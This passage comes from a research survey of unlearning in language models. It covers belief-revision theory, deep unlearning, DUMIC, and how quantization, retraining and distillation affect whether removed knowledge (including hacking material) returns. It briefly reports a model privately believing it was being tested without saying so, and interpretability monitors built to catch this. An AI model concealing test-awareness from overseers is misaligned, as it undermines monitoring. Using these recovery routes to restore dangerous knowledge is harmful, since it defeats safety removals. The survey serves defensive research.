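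Reading neurons has been better at exposing bad removals than at making good ones. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined released models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese report on the study, says the researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of each answer, instead of asking it for a letter from A to D. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

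The report describes two ways that unlearning methods hide answers. Gradient ascent, NPO, TAR and a variant of NPO mostly block the answer near the output. The model seems to work it out in its middle layers, and then a group of neurons that are active on all text, now many times stronger than before, suppresses it. With other methods, text about cybersecurity triggers activity that disrupts the rest of the computation, as one would expect from training like RMU's. These other methods appear most effective on the ordinary test. In some models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons made some of the correct answers rank first again.

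Knowing the neurons or features would not by itself make the weights readable either. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that a model has to pass all its concepts through the same fairly short running vector. As a result, the weights can show a strong connection between two parts that never work together. An editor who searched the weights for a link between "newspaper owner" and "secret council" might find one that does nothing.

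Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have meanwhile stopped treating a full account of a model as their main goal. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety. Lindsey announced a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), towards work that could help within about 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the company urgently needed tools to catch misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words.

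Lindsey reports good progress in translating a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Their tool revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The owner of the council model could use such a tool to check whether the model still takes an editor's denial as proof of guilt while giving a polite answer, but the tool would not show which weights to change.

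## Can a belief be removed while the beliefs that support it stay?

Even a developer who could delete any single belief from a model would have to decide which ones to delete. Suppose the developer deletes the council model's belief that the council decides who edits the large newspapers. The model still believes that the newspapers' owners approve every new editor, and that the owners are fronts for the council. Together, these two beliefs imply the deleted one, and a model that reasons well may infer it again unprompted.

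Philosophers and computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1980s, in a field called belief revision. They were thinking about people and databases, but much of what they found applies to language models.

### Giving up a belief in logic

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson set out what became the standard theory of belief change, known as AGM after their initials, in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). It describes a believer by a set of sentences, *K*, that contains everything that follows logically from its members. No person or model draws every consequence of what it believes, so the philosopher Isaac Levi took *K* to be what a believer is committed to, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006). Levi's reading suits unlearning because people can draw a conclusion that the model has missed.

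In AGM, giving up a belief *p* is called contraction, written *K* ÷ *p*. The result must be a part of *K* that no longer implies *p*, and it should lose as little else as possible. In the council model, the claim that the council chooses the editors follows from two beliefs, that the owners approve every editor and that the owners are fronts. To stop being committed to the claim, the model has to give up at least one of these beliefs, but logic doesn't determine which.

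AGM leaves that choice to a selection function. We first list the remainders, which are the largest parts of *K* that do not imply *p*. If we consider only the three sentences in the example, there are two remainders, each containing one support. The selection function then picks the remainders most worth keeping, and the believer keeps only what those remainders have in common. One support stays if the function picks one remainder, but both are removed if it picks both, because the two remainders have nothing in common.

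Picking the best remainders requires a ranking of beliefs. Gärdenfors later proposed ranking them by epistemic entrenchment, meaning how useful a belief is in inquiry and deliberation. A law of nature is more entrenched than a single observation because it explains more, so the observation should go first. With *p* < *q* for "*q* is more entrenched than *p*", and leaving aside logical truths, which nobody can give up, the rule for contraction is:

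*q* stays in *K* ÷ *p* if and only if *q* is in *K* and *p* < (*p* or *q*).

The condition on the right is hard to read, but *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* (Bonanno, 2023) proves that AGM contraction is equivalent to a much more natural test, in which a believer who gives up *p* keeps exactly those beliefs that they also hold on the supposition that *p* is false. A prosecutor who believes a defendant is guilty because of a confession, and then learns that it was extorted, can ask what they would still believe about the case if the defendant were innocent.

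This ranking is a problem here because it is the believer's own. To a convinced conspiracist, the council explains nearly everything in the news, while the fact that owners approve editors explains very little. If the model gives up its least entrenched beliefs first, it will give up the fact about owners and keep its belief in the council. A developer who wants the opposite has to impose a different ranking.

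### Does everything come back with the claim?

AGM contraction also has a property called recovery, which is the most debated part of the theory:

*K* ⊆ (*K* ÷ *p*) + *p*.

The plus sign means adding *p* and drawing all the consequences. So if a believer gives up *p* and later accepts it again, every belief lost with it returns.

This follows from the aim of losing as little as possible. For any other belief *q* in *K*, the set also contains "if *p*, then *q*". That sentence never helps derive *p*, so a minimal contraction keeps it. The council model would give up its belief that the council exists but still hold "if the council exists, it had that reporter dismissed", along with a similar conditional for each of its other lost beliefs. One persuasive assertion that the council exists would then restore the whole worldview, so the contraction counts as suppression by the criteria in the first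 section.

Recovery is also doubtful as an account of how people should reason. In one counterexample from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. They learn that the book is a novel and stop believing that she had any children. A reliable source then tells them that she had a child. Recovery would restore their belief in both the son and the daughter, though their only evidence for either was the novel.

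In a stranger example, you believe that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal. You then give up the belief that he is a criminal, so you also have to give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. Later you learn that he is a shoplifter. Shoplifters are criminals, so you again believe that George is a criminal and, by recovery, that he is a mass murderer.

Bonanno defends recovery when contraction means temporarily supposing something. If we merely imagine that *p* is false and then stop imagining it, we should end up where we began. That seems right, but Bonanno grants that recovery is open to question when contraction is an actual change of belief, which is what the owner of the council model wants.

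One alternative, severe withdrawal, keeps a belief only if it is more entrenched than the one the believer gives up. It avoids recovery, but Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2016) note in *Studies on Brutal Contraction and Severe Withdrawal* that it has an implausible property called expulsiveness. Given any two beliefs that are not logical truths, such as that your car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, at least one cannot be given up without also giving up the other. Garapa and colleagues also report a proposal by Lindström and Rabinowicz that any reasonable contraction lies somewhere between AGM and severe withdrawal.

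A more promising approach drops the assumption that *K* contains all its own consequences. A belief base lists only the beliefs that someone holds independently, and anything derived from them disappears when its support does. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will back a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob infers the second from the first, because he believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party backs it. When both learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. Two models that give identical answers could likewise react differently to the same edit.

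Belief bases also allow a simple method called kernel contraction, in which we find every minimal set of beliefs that implies *p* and remove at least one belief from each. Recovery no longer has to hold. Recent work on unlearning uses much the same method.

### Deep unlearning

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in language models. In the paper's example, the fact to remove is that Camila Flores has a child called Wyatt Ross. If the model retains the facts that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Wyatt's father, the removed fact still follows from a simple rule about families.

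Their definition starts from the set *K* of facts that the model knew before unlearning and a fixed set of rules for deriving facts from other facts. The deductive closure Ω(*K*) is the smallest set that contains *K* and everything the rules yield from it. Let *U* be the set of facts that an unlearning method actually removed. The method has deeply unlearned the fact *k* if

*k* ∉ Ω(*K* \ *U*),

so that nobody can derive *k* from what is left. A deep unlearning set is minimal if putting back any part of it makes *k* derivable again. There are often several minimal sets, just as the owner of the council model could cut either of two supports.

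Wu and colleagues score a method on two measures. Recall asks how much of a minimal set the method removed, using whichever minimal set *U*\* gives the best result:

recall = max over *U*\* of |*U* ∩ *U*\*| / |*U*\*|.

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that *U*\* that the model retains. A perfect method scores 1 on both measures. Finding the best *U*\* exactly can take impractically long, so the evaluation uses the best of many minimal sets generated at random.

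For the test, the researchers invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as jobs and birthplaces, and wrote 48 rules for deriving one family relationship from others. They fine-tuned GPT2-XL, Phi-1.5, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on these facts, then tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time, with four methods. The first two were gradient ascent and NPO. The third, task vectors, trains the model further on the target fact and then moves the weights in the opposite direction. The fourth, named after the paper *Who's Harry Potter*, keeps the original weights and lowers the probability of words that such further training made more likely.

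No method unlearned even a single fact deeply, that is, along with the facts that support it, without also removing too many facts the model should have kept. When recall reached at least 0.8, the best average accuracy was 0.77, for gradient ascent on Llama 2, so the model lost on average at least 23% of the facts it should have kept. When accuracy had to stay at 0.8 or above, the best recall was 0.75. Gradient ascent easily removed the target fact alone.

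The recall threshold of 0.8 was also lenient. Making *k* impossible to derive requires removing some minimal set completely, which gives a recall of exactly 1, so *k* is still derivable at any true recall below 1.

The damage was worst among facts close to the target. With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, accuracy stayed above 0.8 on biographical facts but fell to about 0.6 on family relationships. The three better methods did less damage in the Llama models than in the two smaller ones, and Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models capture the connections between facts better.

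These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are small and old, and had only just learned the facts through fine-tuning. The definition remains more useful, though it assumes that strict rules connect the facts, and most support is looser. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of someone who attends a company's board meetings and signs its executive decisions. Neither fact proves that the person is the chief executive, but together they suggest it.

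Wei and colleagues therefore replaced the rules with a second language model acting as a judge. For each of 200 real facts per model, they collected related facts that the model still believed with reasonable confidence after unlearning. The judge rated from 0 to 5 how well the target fact could be inferred from these alone. In most settings, counting the related facts lowered the measured effectiveness of unlearning by at least 20%. For example, one model seemed to have forgotten that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it still believed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owns Brookfield Place, so the judge could infer the missing fact. These related facts make the inference reasonable without proving it, and inferences like this can be enough to preserve a worldview.

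### Cutting as few supports as possible

An obvious remedy is to remove the supporting beliefs as well. In September 2026, Wang, Niu and colleagues tried this in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* on two much larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. They also developed a method, DUMIC, for removing only as many supporting beliefs as necessary. They targeted facts from the Harry Potter novels. For example, a model that no longer stores the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it if it stores the fact that Arthur Weasley is the father of both.

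DUMIC first searches for routes from the subject of the target fact to its object. It prompts the model for facts about Ron, then for facts about each person or thing in the answer, and so on for a limited number of steps. The answers may leave out something relevant, so the search also decodes the model's intermediate activations into words and follows up names missing from the answers. On Gemma, this decoding step raised the share of targets with at least one usable route from 76% to 93%.

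Many routes connect two names without supporting the target, so DUMIC uses a second language model to check whether the facts on each route support it. DUMIC discards routes that fail this check, along with facts that the original model doesn't reliably recall.

The last step treats the remaining facts as links in a network and looks for a minimum cut, a standard problem in computer science. A cut is a set of links whose removal breaks every route from one point to another. Each link has a cost, here the model's confidence *u*(*t*) in the fact *t*, and the program finds the cut *C* with the lowest total:

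minimise Σ *u*(*t*) over all facts *t* in *C*, where *C* contains at least one fact from every route.

The facts in the cut go into the forget set with the target, and an ordinary unlearning method is then applied to the whole set. This is kernel contraction with a weight on each fact. Wang and colleagues use confidence as the weight, to estimate how much the model would lose by forgetting that fact.

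The experiment compared three forget sets built from the same targets. On Qwen, the first set contained only the 100 targets, the second added every support found, for a total of 616 examples, and the third added only the minimum cut, for a total of 236. The table gives the results for NPO combined with training on a retain set. The forgetting score measures how far the supporting routes are broken. Local knowledge is the share of nearby facts on which the model gives the same answer as before.

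| What the method removed | Gemma: forgetting | Gemma: local knowledge | Qwen: forgetting | Qwen: local knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Targets and all supports found | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.891 |

The minimum cut worked well on Qwen, where it achieved most of the extra forgetting and kept most of the local knowledge. On Gemma it achieved only about a third of the extra forgetting. Removing every support made Gemma's forgetting score nearly perfect but changed its answers to about 80% of the neighbouring questions. Gemma's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, was then 0.748, compared with 0.762 when only the targets were removed, so checking MMLU alone would have missed the damage.

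The forgetting score is also flawed. It counts a route as fully broken if the model gets any fact on it wrong or answers "unknown", so a ruined model gets full marks. When Wang and colleagues used plain gradient ascent to remove every support from Gemma, the forgetting score was a perfect 1.000, but local knowledge and reasoning both scored zero. The local knowledge score leaves out the supporting facts, so it never counts the loss of a true supporting belief as damage.

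Part of DUMIC's advantage also comes from its larger training set. Enlarging the targets-only set to 236 examples raised the forgetting score on Qwen from 0.555 to 0.716, about halfway to DUMIC's 0.883. DUMIC still scored 0.033 to 0.167 higher with all five unlearning methods that Wang and colleagues tried, but it also lost more local knowledge every time.

Forgetting weakened as the number of targets grew, which is the most worrying result for removing a worldview. On Qwen, the average forgetting score across the five methods fell from 0.991 with 50 targets to 0.915 with 100 and 0.729 with 200. For one variant of NPO, the score fell from 0.996 to 0.485. Wang and colleagues started with the targets that had the most known supporting routes, and they suggest that the search may have found a smaller share of the routes for later targets. If so, a better search would help. But a worldview could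 easily contain thousands of claims, and nobody has shown that the method works at that scale.

Computing time is a smaller concern. The search took about 80 seconds per target on Qwen, so 10,000 claims would take just over nine days at that rate.

### What the cheapest cut removes

The individual numerical values matter even more than the scale. Suppose there are two ways the model can reach the claim that the council decides who edits the newspapers. The numbers here are made up for illustration.

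- The owners are fronts for the council (confidence 0.6).
- The council holds the owners' debts and dictates their decisions (confidence 0.5).
- The owners approve every new editor (confidence 0.9).

One route combines the claim about fronts with the owners' power to approve editors. The other combines the claim about debts with that same power. There are two sensible ways to break both routes:

- remove the claims about fronts and debts, at a cost of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1
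- remove the belief that the owners approve every new editor, at a cost of 0.9.

The minimum cut removes the well-supported and perhaps true belief that owners approve editors, and leaves the model convinced that the council owns the press through fronts and debts. If a user then mentions that owners approve editors, the missing premise is back and the deleted conclusion follows again.

The algorithm has worked as it should, but confidence measures how firmly the model holds a belief, which is a poor guide to whether the belief deserves to stay. The mismatch gets worse as the worldview becomes more entrenched. If the model held both conspiracy claims at 0.95, removing them would mean giving up 1.9 in total confidence, and the algorithm would favor removing the true belief even more strongly.

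The arrangement of the routes may also be typical. Conspiracy theories usually attach many false claims to a few ordinary facts that everyone accepts, such as that newspapers have owners and that owners have power. Many routes pass through these facts, so a program that tries to remove as little as possible will tend to cut them.

A developer could change the penalty for removing each belief. If the penalty were 0.1 for a false belief and 1 for a true one, removing the claims about fronts and debts would carry a total penalty of 0.2, and the minimum cut would select the right beliefs to remove. This seems well worth trying, since the rest of DUMIC would work unchanged. But someone would have to judge whether each supporting belief is true, which is feasible for the 616 examples in the experiment and much harder for a whole worldview. It would also be hard to set a penalty for an attitude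 such as "official denials are a sign of guilt", which is sometimes reasonable and isn't simply true or false.

### Leaving the supports in place on purpose

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its method suppresses the target fact with NPO while training the model to keep its old answers about ten closely related facts. The aim is to make the model forget, for example, that Einstein won the Nobel Prize without making it vague about the rest of his life.

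They also tested indirect questions, which reach the target through one or two other facts. In question-and-answer form, Llama 3 8B failed 11% of these before unlearning and all of them after, compared with only 41% after ordinary NPO. The score on facts about the same subjects that are not closely linked to the target fell slightly, from 0.728 to 0.698.

So a model can stop producing a belief, even when a question leads up to it, while nearby beliefs stay. That is useful if the only worry is what the model tells its users. But a person or another program can still ask for the related facts one by one and combine them. When those facts imply the target belief, the method fails the test for deep unlearning by design, because it keeps them, and the belief is thoroughly suppressed rather than removed. The council model, for example, would never name the council as the power behind the editors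 but would still describe the owners as the council's fronts.

### When nobody can say what the right result is

In all these experiments, researchers assume that someone knows which beliefs should remain. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often no one knows this. They list twelve open problems, the most basic of which concern what a model should believe after an edit rather than how to achieve it.

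One problem is that a new fact usually leaves many possibilities open. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and there is no agreed way to assign probabilities to these options. Denials leave especially many possibilities open. If we learn that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, we still know almost nothing about where the prime minister lives now.

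Removing a worldview means denying many claims. Once the model stops attributing the reporter's job loss to the council, it needs another answer, even if that answer is "I don't know." The developer may be able to look up the correct answer in this case, but no one will have written it down for thousands of other events that the model once explained by the council.

Another problem is that the same evidence should change a belief by different amounts, depending on the believer's other beliefs. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about ravens. Suppose you want to know whether all ravens are black, and every raven you have seen so far was black. If there is only one object you haven't seen, and it turns out to be a green apple, the question is settled. If there are billions of unseen objects, seeing the apple is almost no evidence. So we can't judge whether a model responded sensibly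 to an edit without knowing its background beliefs, and Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on editing that had taken such beliefs into account. The council model has learned to believe that newspapers often lie, so a newspaper's denial should be only weak evidence of innocence to it.

An editing method also receives only a sentence and its new ending, with no source or reason for the change. A person who hears that the Space Needle is in London can ask who said so and whether they were joking. Hase and colleagues see no strong reason to expect a few training steps towards the new ending to work like rational revision, because predicting the next word of a fixed body of text never required a model to revise its beliefs.

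To test this, they built a small world that does have a right answer. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata and made some depend on others, so that where someone studied affects what job they probably have. They trained a small language model, with 83 million weights, on sentences about this world, and fitted a statistical model to the same sentences. The statistical model applies the rules of probability exactly, so it gives the correct degree of belief after any new evidence.

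They then edited the language model, for example by changing where a person had studied. The model got the edited sentence right every time. When the edit should also have changed its answer about a linked fact, such as the person's job, it was right 1% of the time. In one example, it accepted the claim about the new university but still did not accept the sentence stating that this claim was true.

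The 1% is a poor guide to how today's models would behave, because this model was very small and, as Hase and colleagues point out, lacked some basic logical skills that larger ones have. But it shows a second way for a worldview to survive. On the belief-base approach, a belief that is only derived from other beliefs disappears when its support does. The language model behaved more like Abe, who holds each belief separately. If the council model is like that, it could stop believing in the council but still believe that the reporter had come too close to the truth.

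Wang and colleagues describe editing as working forwards from a premise to its consequences, and deep unlearning as working backwards from a conclusion to its supports. To remove the council theory, a developer would have to do both, and decide at each step which connected beliefs are part of the theory and which are simply true.

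## Does the removed material come back, and can removal be made to last?

Suppose the owner of the council model correctly lists the beliefs to remove and runs an unlearning method on all of them. The model no longer endorses the theory, however people word the question. A month later, a customer fine-tunes it on a newspaper archive that happens to contain a few of the old council articles. The model again blames bank failures on the council, although there was nothing about banks in the archive.

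Removed material can come back after a small amount of further training, which researchers call relearning. This is a practical danger, because developers routinely fine-tune models, and also one of the best tests of whether a belief was really gone. A model that lacks a fact can learn it only from the new texts, and should need about as long as a model that never had it. If the fact returns much faster, or returns even though the new texts leave it out, then the developer had suppressed the fact without removing it from the weights.

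### Retraining on part of the material

The speed at which a model relearns a removed fact is hard to interpret by itself, because researchers can rarely train a comparison model that never had the fact. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by randomly splitting the removed facts into two groups, retraining the model on the first and testing it on the second. They chose facts that can't be inferred from each other, such as the years of unrelated events in the 20th century, so anything the model regained about the second group had to come from its weights.

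Their standard for removal is strict. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it dated from 1949 and that the model had learned that year instead. After a true removal, nobody could tell from the weights which of the two years the model had once known. With *Y* for the answer, θ for the trained weights and *U* for the unlearning method, the condition is

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0,

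where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They tuned each method so that the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on material it should keep. Their recovery rate is the treated model's accuracy on *V* after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This rate slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing among four answers already scores 25%. If the original model got 70% right, a rate of 88% would mean the treated model recovered about 81% of the original's above-chance accuracy.

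More aggressive unlearning did not stop the removed material from coming back. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU, an unlearning method, until accuracy on the material to keep had dropped to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the unlearned dates.

Facts the model had only just learned were harder to recover after some removal methods. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on made-up birthdays and then removed them. After removal by gradient difference or by training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, not far above guessing, but it stayed high after RMU. They suspect fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They used only one dataset, but the result is a reason to distrust tests like TOFU, which teach a model fictional facts shortly before removing them.

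Retraining on some dates brought back others, most likely because unlearning had taught the model a general habit of not answering such questions, and retraining removed that habit. Deeb and Roger also built a harder case, in which a model hid some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35% before retraining and 83% after. A model that passes the test may still hold the material, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on *T* might not uncover *V*.

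For worldviews, this is the most important of the relearning results. Deeb and Roger needed independent facts, because otherwise the model could have worked out *V* from *T*, but the beliefs in a worldview support one another. Retraining the council model on articles about how the council appoints editors could therefore bring back the rest of the theory in two ways. It may lift the suppression from the whole theory, as retraining did with the dates, and it also supplies premises from which the model can infer much of the rest.

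The owner could tell the two routes apart by training a comparison model, which had never learned the theory, on the same articles. If the comparison model also learned the whole theory, the articles were enough to produce it. If it learned only the articles' contents, the rest of the theory was still in the treated model's weights. Deeb and Roger ran this check for the birthdays, and a model that had not previously been trained on any of them reached at most 31% on *V* after training on *T*.

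### Storing the weights less precisely

A belief can also come back without any further training. Developers often quantize a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) quantized models after unlearning and found that much of the removed material returned (*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*).

In one test, Zhang and colleagues tried to make models forget the Harry Potter novels. They gave each model a passage and scored how closely its continuation matched the real text. The original model scored 99.8. After gradient ascent, combined with a term that kept the model's behaviour on other text close to the original, it scored 13.0. A model trained without the novels scored 14.3, so the removal looked complete. But when the researchers rounded the treated model's weights to 4 bits each, its score rose to 75.6,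 compared with 85.3 for the original model rounded in the same way. Across the methods that try to protect general ability, the treated models retained on average 21% of the target knowledge before rounding and 83% after.

Rounding can't put the text of a novel into a model, so the text must have been recoverable from the weights all along. The arithmetic explains how. With *N* bits per weight, a simple version of quantization replaces each weight *w* with

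*Q*(*w*) = Δ · round(*w* / Δ), where Δ = max|*w*| / 2^(*N*−1).

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. With 4 bits, Δ is 25, and every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 rounds to 0. If unlearning moved a weight from 3 to 5, rounding erases the change. With 8 bits, Δ is about 1.56, so the two values become about 3.1 and 4.7 and the change survives. Zhang and colleagues found that 8-bit storage made little difference.

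Unlearning methods make small changes to avoid harming the rest of the model. In the standard tests, the training steps are at most about a thirtieth of the size used in Llama 3 8B's original training. Zhang and colleagues tried larger steps, confined to the parts of the model that most affected the target. When they combined this with NPO and training on a retain set, the score on the novels after rounding fell from 66.0 to 0, and the score on a truthfulness test did not fall. With gradient ascent in place of NPO, the truthfulness score fell from 35.1 to 0.2. The results depended heavily on the settings, so larger steps are only a partial fix. There is also a trade-off between avoiding collateral damage and making removal last, because the smaller the change to the weights, the more easily rounding can undo it.

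### Why the changes are so easy to undo

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) gives a more detailed explanation. It examines the directions in which unlearning moves a model's activations. For texts on one subject, activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, finds these directions and ranks them by the amount of variation. In Llama 3.1 8B, a few dominant components account for most of the variation, and a long tail of minor components accounts for the rest. Xiao and colleagues interpret the dominant components as what many texts have in common, and the minor ones as what is particular to individual texts.

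Let *h*ₒ, *h*ᵤ and *h*ᵣ be an activation in the original model, after unlearning and after retraining, and let *vₖ* be the direction of component *k*. The share of the change that retraining reverses is

recovery(*k*) = ⟨*h*ᵤ − *h*ᵣ, *vₖ*⟩ / ⟨*h*ᵤ − *h*ₒ, *vₖ*⟩,

where the angle brackets measure how far a change goes in the direction *vₖ*. A value of 1 means that retraining undid the whole change. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly moved the dominant components, and that retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change there. It reversed much less of the change in the minor ones.

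They also derived the pattern from a simplified model of training, which treats its effects as linear. If σ*ₖ*² is the variance along component *k* and *c* is a constant, then after *n* steps of retraining

recovery(*k*) ≈ 1 − exp(−*c* σ*ₖ*² *n*).

By the time retraining has reversed 95% of the change along one component, it has reversed only about 3% along a component with a hundredth of the variance. Reaching 95% there would take a hundred times as many steps. Ordinary unlearning mostly moves activations in the directions that are easiest to move, which are also the easiest to move back.

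The proposed remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the average activation's direction and the leading components before computing how much the model still has to forget. This forces training to work on the minor components. Xiao and colleagues added MCU to MLP Breaking, which turns the outputs of the MLP blocks away from their original directions on the target text. They also combined MCU with CIR, an existing technique that removes dominant components from each weight update. The table gives their results for hacking knowledge. The original model scored 57.6% on the hacking questions and 65.1% on MMLU, the general-knowledge test.

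| Method | General knowledge | Hacking, after unlearning | Hacking, after retraining | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 28.4 |
| with MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% | 26.0 |
| with CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% | 17.0 |
| with both | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 5.7 |

MCU alone did little, but adding it to CIR reduced the gap from 17.0 to 5.7 points and hardly affected general knowledge. About half of that improvement comes from a higher score before retraining (25.9% with both techniques, 20.2% with CIR alone), so the scores after retraining are a better guide. Measured from the 25% expected from guessing, the model with CIR alone regained about 37% of the original knowledge, and the model with both regained about 20%.

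The explanation has good support. When Xiao and colleagues subtracted random or middling components instead of the leading ones, the gap stayed above 17 points. But they tested only retraining, so the method might still fail if someone stores the weights at lower precision.

If the dominant components do hold what many texts have in common, this account suggests that a worldview would be hard to remove durably. The individual claims about the council might lie largely in the minor components, where MCU could remove them durably. But the habit of reading every official denial as proof of guilt appears in thousands of texts, so it could lie in the dominant components, where retraining would easily restore it. Nobody has located such a habit in this way, but researchers could test the prediction.

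### Models that regain nothing

A model that relearns nothing has not necessarily undergone a successful removal. In September 2026, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared changes inside treated models with how much those models relearned. For a body of text *C*, they measured how sensitive the model's prediction error *L* is to each weight θ*ᵢ*:

*F*ᵢ(*C*) = average over texts *x* in *C* of (∂*L*(*x*) / ∂θ*ᵢ*)².

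They then calculated the percentage by which unlearning had changed these values on the target material, on neighbouring material the model should keep, and on general text from Wikipedia.

Researchers retrained 11 unlearned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on dangerous biology and hacking material. Three copies, made with gradient ascent, gradient difference and a method called LoKU+FILA, regained at most about one percentage point of accuracy. Unlearning had also changed these models on general text and made them bad at nearly everything, so their small gains don't show that these removals were the most durable. Three others regained almost nothing because unlearning had hardly changed them.

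The remaining five methods had changed the model on the target while leaving it mostly intact on general text, and retraining restored between 6 and 30 points. RMU, one of the least destructive methods, had cut accuracy on the dangerous questions by 48% of its original value. Retraining restored 27 points, which must be more than half of the loss. Even these five methods were not very precise, since only RMU had changed the model more on the target than on neighbouring subjects. DPO, for example, had changed it by 7.6% on the target and 17.8% on neighbouring subjects.

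So no method in the test achieved what the owner of the council model wants, a large and lasting change on the target that leaves everything else working. The test covered one model and one kind of material, and did not include later methods such as MCU. A wider review, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), covered research up to the middle of 2026, mainly on gradient-based methods. It similarly found no method that makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the material.

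### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

If the old weights keep the material, a developer can throw them away and keep only the model's behaviour. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed why this might be necessary in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small model (100 million weights) on English and Korean, and a comparison model on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until it gave nearly the same probabilities as the English-only model on text in both languages. Yet when they retrained both on Korean, the fine-tuned model learned it much faster.

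The researchers also trained a randomly initialized model to imitate the English-only model. It too behaved like the English-only model, but it learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, where the target was multiplication and division. These results are a serious problem for the definition of approximate unlearning, which requires a repaired model to be close to a retrained one. If a developer measures closeness by behaviour, a model can meet the definition almost perfectly and still contain everything that was supposed to be removed.

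In distillation, one model, the student, is trained on the outputs of another, the teacher. No perfect teacher exists in practice, so Lee and colleagues applied an ordinary unlearning method to the original model and trained a fresh student on the treated model's outputs. The student relearned the removed material far more slowly than its teacher did, in some cases about as slowly as a model trained without it. The likely reason is that the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, which show the abilities the teacher still uses but carry little trace of those that unlearning only suppressed.

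Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the treated model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. With *N* for a set of random numbers, the damaged weights are

θ(damaged) = (1 − α) θ(treated) + α β *N*.

When α is 0, nothing changes, and when α and β are both 1, the student starts from scratch. Between these settings, more damage makes the removal more durable but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the compute that retraining would take. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. This is useful for removing a worldview, because nobody has a full list of the texts that taught it, but a developer could collect a small sample.

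Those figures come from the small language and arithmetic models. On Gemma 2 2B, a real but modestly sized model, UNDO made dangerous knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance of durability and damage. Lee and colleagues suggest that the repair was too short, since it used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. This is plausible, but the most impressive results still have to be shown on a large model. Even 60% of the cost of pretraining is a huge sum for a leading model, though it is easier to justify if a company was going to distil the model anyway, as many do to make a smaller and cheaper version.

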